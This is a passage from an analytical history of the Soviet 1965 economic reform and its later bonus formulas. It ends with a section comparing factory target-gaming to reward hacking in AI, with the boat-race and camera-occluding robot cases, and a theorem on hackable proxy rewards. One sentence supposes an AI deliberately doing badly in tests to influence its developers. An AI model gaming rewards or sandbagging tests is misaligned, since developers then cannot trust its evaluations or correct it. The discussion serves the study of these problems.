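Baydakov and Mau put Soviet growth in the five-year plan of 1966 to 1970 at between 3.5 and 5.5 percent a year, and describe this as an acceleration. That description depends on the starting point, because growth had slowed badly by the end of Khrushchev's rule. Harrison, who uses a longer period, finds that output per head grew by 3.5 percent a year between 1964 and 1973, slightly less than over the previous 14 years. He argues that the fast growth of the 1950s was largely a continued recovery from the war and would have faded under any policy.

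The timing makes it hard to give the reform much credit. In 1966 the converted plants produced only 8 percent of industrial output, and nearly half of all enterprises were still outside the system in 1968. Garvy adds that other policies, many begun under Khrushchev, were in effect in the same years, including higher minimum wages, more emphasis on new technology and greater freedom for workers to change jobs. He considers it almost impossible to separate their effects from those of the reform.

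Garvy also cites comparisons of converted and unconverted enterprises, made while the transfer was under way, and concludes from them that the reform's immediate effect was modest. Because the better plants converted first, these comparisons should overstate the effect, so a modest difference in the reform's favour is weak evidence that it did much.

### Why the reform stalled

Garvy writes that the term "economic reform" had nearly disappeared by the Communist Party congress of March 1971. The authorities then brought back some abolished targets, including one for enterprises' labour productivity. Some ministries experimented with targets for wage cost per unit of output, and in July 1971 individual enterprises began to receive separate sales targets for technologically advanced products.

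The economist Gregory Grossman had predicted a retreat of this kind in an article of late 1966, reprinted in the House Subcommittee on International Trade's *The Fiat-Soviet Auto Plant and Communist Economic Reforms* (1967). He reasoned that the government, fearing inflation, would hold prices so low that customers would want more than industry could produce. Officials would then have to ration the important materials. To be sure of having those materials to ration, including the less profitable ones, they would order factories to produce set quantities. Such orders tend to multiply until most of the important decisions are back at the centre. Grossman still expected some parts of the reform to survive, among them the sales target and the charge for capital.

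Planners kept control of supplies. Garvy found that the contracts factories could now sign with their suppliers settled little more than details such as delivery dates. In the early results, the engineering plants that Fedorenko studied had a reason to sell more but could not get the metal they needed.

Grossman explains why even a well-meaning official would have taken back control. Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, adds that ministry officials had their own reasons. The reform changed how ministries judged factories, but the leadership still judged ministries largely by their factories' output of major products, so a minister whose factories raised profits by making less steel would be in trouble. Even with fewer formal targets, ministries could still interfere by dismissing directors, controlling their bonuses and granting or withholding favours. Hewett writes that ministries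 had reversed the cuts in compulsory targets by the early 1970s.

Garvy puts more weight on resistance, citing "downright sabotage" by bureaucrats who felt threatened. Kosygin seems to have agreed. Baydakov and Mau quote him as saying that Gosplan and the Ministry of Finance had "in essence, ruined economic reform". He had an obvious interest in blaming others, but the complaint is plausible because both bodies stood to lose control. Hewett's account helps explain much of the resistance, since officials who would be held responsible for missing steel had good reason to obstruct a reform that made steel harder to guarantee.

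Not all directors wanted more freedom, since those who knew how to bargain with a ministry had little to gain from learning to deal with customers. Garvy reports that many waited to see what would happen and that some resisted openly. Baydakov and Mau cite a survey of 250 directors of converted enterprises in Siberia, in which fewer than a fifth wanted to set their own prices and only half wanted to make their own investment decisions.

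Baydakov and Mau stress the political limits on the reform. In 1968 Czechoslovakia combined market reforms with demands for democracy, and Soviet leaders concluded that the reforms had led to the demands. The following year Anatoly Bachurin, who had chaired the commission that converted the first factories, was involved in a proposal to let large exporters trade abroad on their own account. The foreign trade minister complained to the Politburo and called him the "Soviet Ota Šik", after the economist behind the Czechoslovak reforms. This fear helps explain why the leadership did not later free prices, the step that Grossman's argument required. It cannot explain the original design, because the government had already decided in 1965 to keep fixed prices and rationed supplies.

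Baydakov and Mau also give an economic reason, which recalls the objections of 1962. Enterprises with their own money preferred to pay it out right away, so incomes grew faster than the supply of goods, and by the early 1970s shortages were permanent. The leadership chose to halt the reform rather than risk financial instability. Their last explanation, the jump in oil prices, fits the dates less well. Oil became much more expensive only at the end of 1973, when the old targets were already coming back. The extra revenue did not stop the first reform, though it may have allowed Soviet leaders to put off another attempt.

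## Later repairs to the targets and the lesson drawn for AI, 1971 to 2026

While ministries were taking back their old controls, Soviet planners kept changing the bonus rules. In 1971, at the start of a new five-year plan, they introduced a formula meant to make directors reveal how much their factories could really produce. The economist Martin Weitzman analyzed its logic in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

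### Paying directors for an honest promise

Apart from the ratchet effect, directors could gain more immediately by hiding capacity, because a low estimate brought an easier target that same year. The formula mainly addressed this incentive. Abolishing targets and paying for whatever a factory made would have been simpler, but Weitzman argues that planners needed to know in advance what each factory would produce. A shortage of parts for another factory's machines could be disastrous, and unexpected extra parts were almost worthless.

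Planners began by giving the enterprise a tentative target, a base bonus for meeting it, and three rates, α, β and γ. The enterprise then chose its own target. Each unit above the tentative target raised its planned bonus by β, and each unit below lowered it by β. At the end of the year it earned a further α for each unit above its own target, or lost γ for each unit below:

bonus = base + β × (own target − tentative target) + α × (output − own target), if it met its own target

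bonus = base + β × (own target − tentative target) − γ × (own target − output), if it fell short

The formula works only if α < β < γ. The official instructions set α at least 30 percent below β and γ at least 30 percent above β.

In an invented example, a factory that can make 110 has a tentative target of 100, a base bonus of 10, and rates of 0.7, 1 and 1.3.

| Own target | Base bonus | Added for the higher target | Added or lost on the result | Total bonus |
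|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | +7 | 17 |
| 110 | 10 | +10 | 0 | 20 |
| 120 | 10 | +20 | −13 | 17 |

The director earns the most by promising what he actually expects to produce. Each unit he could have promised but didn't earns him 0.7 instead of 1, while each unit he promises but doesn't deliver earns him 1 and then costs him 1.3. Liberman's scheme of 1962 had no such penalty for promising too much.

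Directors seldom knew their output exactly in advance. Weitzman shows that a director who wants the highest average bonus will choose a target that the factory has a (γ − β) / (γ − α) probability of meeting. In the example this is 0.3 / 0.6, or one half. Planners who wanted safer promises could raise γ to 1.9, which would raise the probability to three quarters. A director who disliked risk would choose an even lower target.

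Ideally, β would reflect the value to the economy of a promised unit, α the value of an unexpected one, and γ the cost of a shortage. Weitzman saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set these rates.

### What the formula left unsolved

Weitzman's analysis takes the factory's inputs and product mix as fixed, so it leaves out most of the distortions of the 1960s. The formula could make a factory's promise more reliable without making the promised quantity more useful. A clothing factory, for example, could truthfully promise a certain value of output and then reach it by using more expensive cloth.

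The ratchet effect also survived. Planners intended to fix the targets and rates for five years at a time, which Weitzman thought would make the problem much less acute, but a good result could still lead to a higher target in the next plan. Suppose the factory in the example promises and makes 110 every year. It earns 20 a year for the first five years. If the planners then raise the tentative target to 110 and leave the base bonus at 10, it earns 10 a year for the next five. A factory that makes only 100 during the first plan earns 10 a year. If its target then stays at 100 and it makes 110, it earns 20 a year during the second plan. Both factories earn 150 over the ten years, but the one that held back had five easier years.

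Snowberger began to analyse this interaction in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1977), using a two-period model in which planners adjust the tentative target to past results and the firm reacts.

Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but wanted to see how it worked in practice. Early reports were patchy. Some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure, and planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply it when something unexpected happened.

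The economist Kushnirsky (1982), who worked for almost 14 years at a research institute under Gosplan before emigrating, gives a less hopeful account in *Soviet Planning*. He recalls that enterprises responded to the lower rate for above-plan output in the 1965 rules by setting even lower targets, because managers faced punishment if they missed the plan and tried to make up for the lower rate by exceeding the plan by more.

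The attempt to make up the loss does not fit the arithmetic above, where a factory that can make 110 loses 3 by promising 100, but the fear of punishment fits it well. If a director felt each missing unit as a loss of 3.7 instead of the official 1.3, because a reprimand or dismissal might follow, Weitzman's result implies a target that the factory could meet nine times out of ten.

### Old and new indicators, 1973 to 1979

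According to Weitzman, the main success indicators by the mid-1970s were the value of output, the profit rate and labour productivity. The value of output was therefore back among the main measures about ten years after Kosygin had demoted it. In Kushnirsky's slightly different account, sales and profitability still determined the basic bonus fund in most industries, but from 1973 the growth of gross output was one of several measures that raised or lowered the fund each year.

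Kushnirsky also dates the return of compulsory productivity targets to 1973. Enterprises had been raising sales by spending more on materials or wages, and their bonus funds had still grown. Gosplan specialists wrote memos about rising production costs and recommended bringing back a cost target. But the leadership had declared 1971 to 1975 a "period of quality", and better products often cost more to make.

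Planners therefore tightened the norms for how much material and energy each product should use. That work relied on physical output figures, so they gradually put more products back into the central plan. The number of products in the plan had fallen from about 4,000 in 1963–64 to about 2,700 in 1968–70, but it was back to about 4,000 by 1981.

Energy suppliers gave the clearest example of a new distortion. When they risked missing the sales plan, especially towards the end of the year, they tried to sell their industrial customers as much energy as possible. Under the gross output target, a surplus might have stayed unsold, but the sales target rewarded suppliers for getting customers to use it. In 1974 and 1975, after the world energy crisis, the authorities abolished the sales target for electricity and gas.

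Enterprises could also meet their total sales target while breaking individual contracts. In 1976 and 1977 planners devised a rule to correct this. If an enterprise planned sales of 100, oversupplied some customers by 10 and undersupplied others by 8, its total came to 102, but planners now counted only 92 towards its bonus. The rule took 128 million roubles out of bonus funds in 1979, yet Kushnirsky reports little effect on deliveries. Planners changed the plans and the product mix so often that they struggled to tell real violations from the effects of their own changes.

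In July 1979 a new decree removed sales as the main basis for bonuses and tied the bonus fund instead to the growth of labour productivity, the share of high-quality products and the fulfilment of delivery contracts. It also changed the measure of productivity from gross output per worker to net output per worker, which leaves out bought-in materials.

Net output was a better target than sales because a clothing factory could no longer gain by switching to more expensive cloth. It counted the cutting and sewing, plus a standard profit, but not the cloth. But planners calculated it from a fixed norm for each product, based largely on wages, so a garment with 8 roubles' worth of sewing counted for about twice as much as one with 4 roubles' worth.

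In 1981, Kushnirsky predicted that enterprises would turn to labour-intensive goods. The decree capped the number of employees, but he thought a factory could still favour such goods within the cap. If so, the most attractive products would be those whose norms allowed for more work than making them required.

### The treadmill of reforms

By 1979 the economist Gertrude Schroeder had named this pattern a "treadmill of reforms". Hewett, who reports the phrase, adds that new reforms were by then arriving every five or six years, roughly in time for the next five-year plan. The 1973 reform, which also tried to shift power from ministries to groups of enterprises called production associations, produced little more than formal mergers. Hewett judged the 1979 decree "virtually stillborn". Kosygin died the next year, and his successor largely abandoned it.

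Kushnirsky describes the cycle as an insider. Planners introduced an indicator as a remedy, its faults became obvious, specialists wrote memos, and a few years later another indicator replaced it. He thinks planners seldom discussed the faults in advance because they had to show some improvement, and they could change the indicators but could not propose changing the system's principles.

Some of his colleagues tried to solve the problem with a universal indicator of how demanding a plan was. One proposal multiplied labour productivity by the use of capacity, and another took the square root of their sum. In 1980, after more than ten years of research, Gosplan instructed supervisors to choose one or sometimes two existing measures for each industry and treat the others as supplementary.

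Kushnirsky thought the reform's basic fault was that managers controlled large national resources without risking any money of their own, and that a better measure would not have saved it. Hewett put more weight on the links between parts of the system, such as prices that did not respond to demand, and on what he called the "battle over exceptions", in which directors supported a reform in principle and then argued that their own factory needed special treatment. These explanations limit how much of the failure can be blamed on the choice of indicator, but they are compatible with the energy case, where the sales target itself gave suppliers a reason to encourage waste.

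### Soviet factories in writing about AI

Designers of AI systems have a similar difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Sometimes it earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking. In one case, a program meant to race a boat circled endlessly to collect bonus items. In another, a robot meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the object.

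People who discuss Goodhart's law in AI often mention Soviet factories, but they usually mean quotas in general, and above all the joke about the nail factory, which they tend to tell as fact. In a longer version, the planners finally set the target by value and the factory makes solid gold nails. Few appear to use the 1965 reform itself as a precedent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) connects reward hacking to Goodhart's law, but its human example is universities that reject the best-qualified applicants to look selective.

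The nail story shows only that a crude target can fail. The 1965 reform could support the stronger claim that a carefully chosen replacement will also be gamed. A mathematical result bears on this claim.

### A theorem about proxy rewards

Skalse and colleagues compare a true reward, which represents what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the program receives. They call the two rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

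Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen.

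That safety disappears if the robot can act with any probability. Suppose it could clean only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Or it could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times out of ten, for an average proxy reward of 0.9 and an average true reward of 1.9. The first policy has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward.

The theorem generalises this to environments with finitely many situations and actions, in which the program can reach every situation and has more than one action to choose from. If the available policies include some policy together with every slight variation on it, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because the total reward is a weighted sum of how often the program takes each action in each situation. When two rewards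 use different weights, some small change in behaviour will raise one total and lower the other.

If the program can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists unless the frequencies with which the policies take each action all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the original statement left out this exception.

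A factory could change its product mix by small amounts, so it was more like the robot that can vary its behaviour freely. By analogy, any indicator that ranked a factory's choices differently from the way its customers did probably left some room for gaming. This supports part of the stronger claim about 1965. But the theorem applies to almost every proxy and does not measure how much harm each one does. Gross output and sales would both count as hackable, although only gross output rewarded a factory for coats that nobody bought. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and leave open when a hackable proxy might be safe enough under limited optimisation.

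Training on a flawed proxy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Pan and colleagues (2022), cited by Skalse and colleagues, built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A direct test of the reform's lesson would require replacing a reward that a program had already gamed and training again, which these experiments did not do.

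*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) deals with repair more directly. It uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that scores best on it does worse, by the true reward, than a chosen reference policy. The paper proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense. The resulting policy may still be far from the best possible, but the proof shows that a repair can be worth making even if the new proxy is imperfect.

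Applying the same test loosely to Soviet industry means checking whether factories served their customers worse under sales and profit targets than under gross output targets. The early comparisons of converted and unconverted plants show no sign that they did, though these comparisons were biased in the reform's favour. The reform could have been a slight improvement even if it gave factories new ways to game their targets.

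### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison is strongest for qualities that nobody measures. Skalse and colleagues describe a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) about proxies that leave out some of what matters. Optimising such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low if each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of other goods. A factory that pursued tonnage at the expense of quality made a similar trade, though customers' basic needs and the assortment plan limited how far it could go.

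The pressure to raise a measure also matters in both cases. Kushnirsky observed that once an indicator gained more influence over the bonus fund, the other indicators got worse. Similarly, a reward may be a fair guide to a program's performance until training optimizes heavily for that reward.

The comparison is weaker for bargaining. Soviet directors negotiated their targets, which is why the 1971 formula paid them for honest promises. A program in training normally cannot negotiate its reward. If an AI system deliberately did badly in tests to influence how its developers treated it later, that would be closer to a director hiding capacity.

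Directors also understood what the planners wanted, as their written complaints to superiors showed, whereas the boat-racing program did not understand that it was supposed to race. The difference is smaller for current language models, which can often explain the purpose of a task. But directors followed the bonus even though they knew what the planners wanted.

The most useful difference is probably that developers can test a reward before relying on it. They can train a program, look for gaming, change the reward and start again from an earlier copy that has no memory of the first attempt. Soviet planners had to test new rules on working factories, whose directors remembered the old ones and expected further changes. But the clothing trials of 1964 were a poor guide to the rest of industry, and a reward that works well in a short or easy test may also fail when a more capable program finds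 a way to exploit it.
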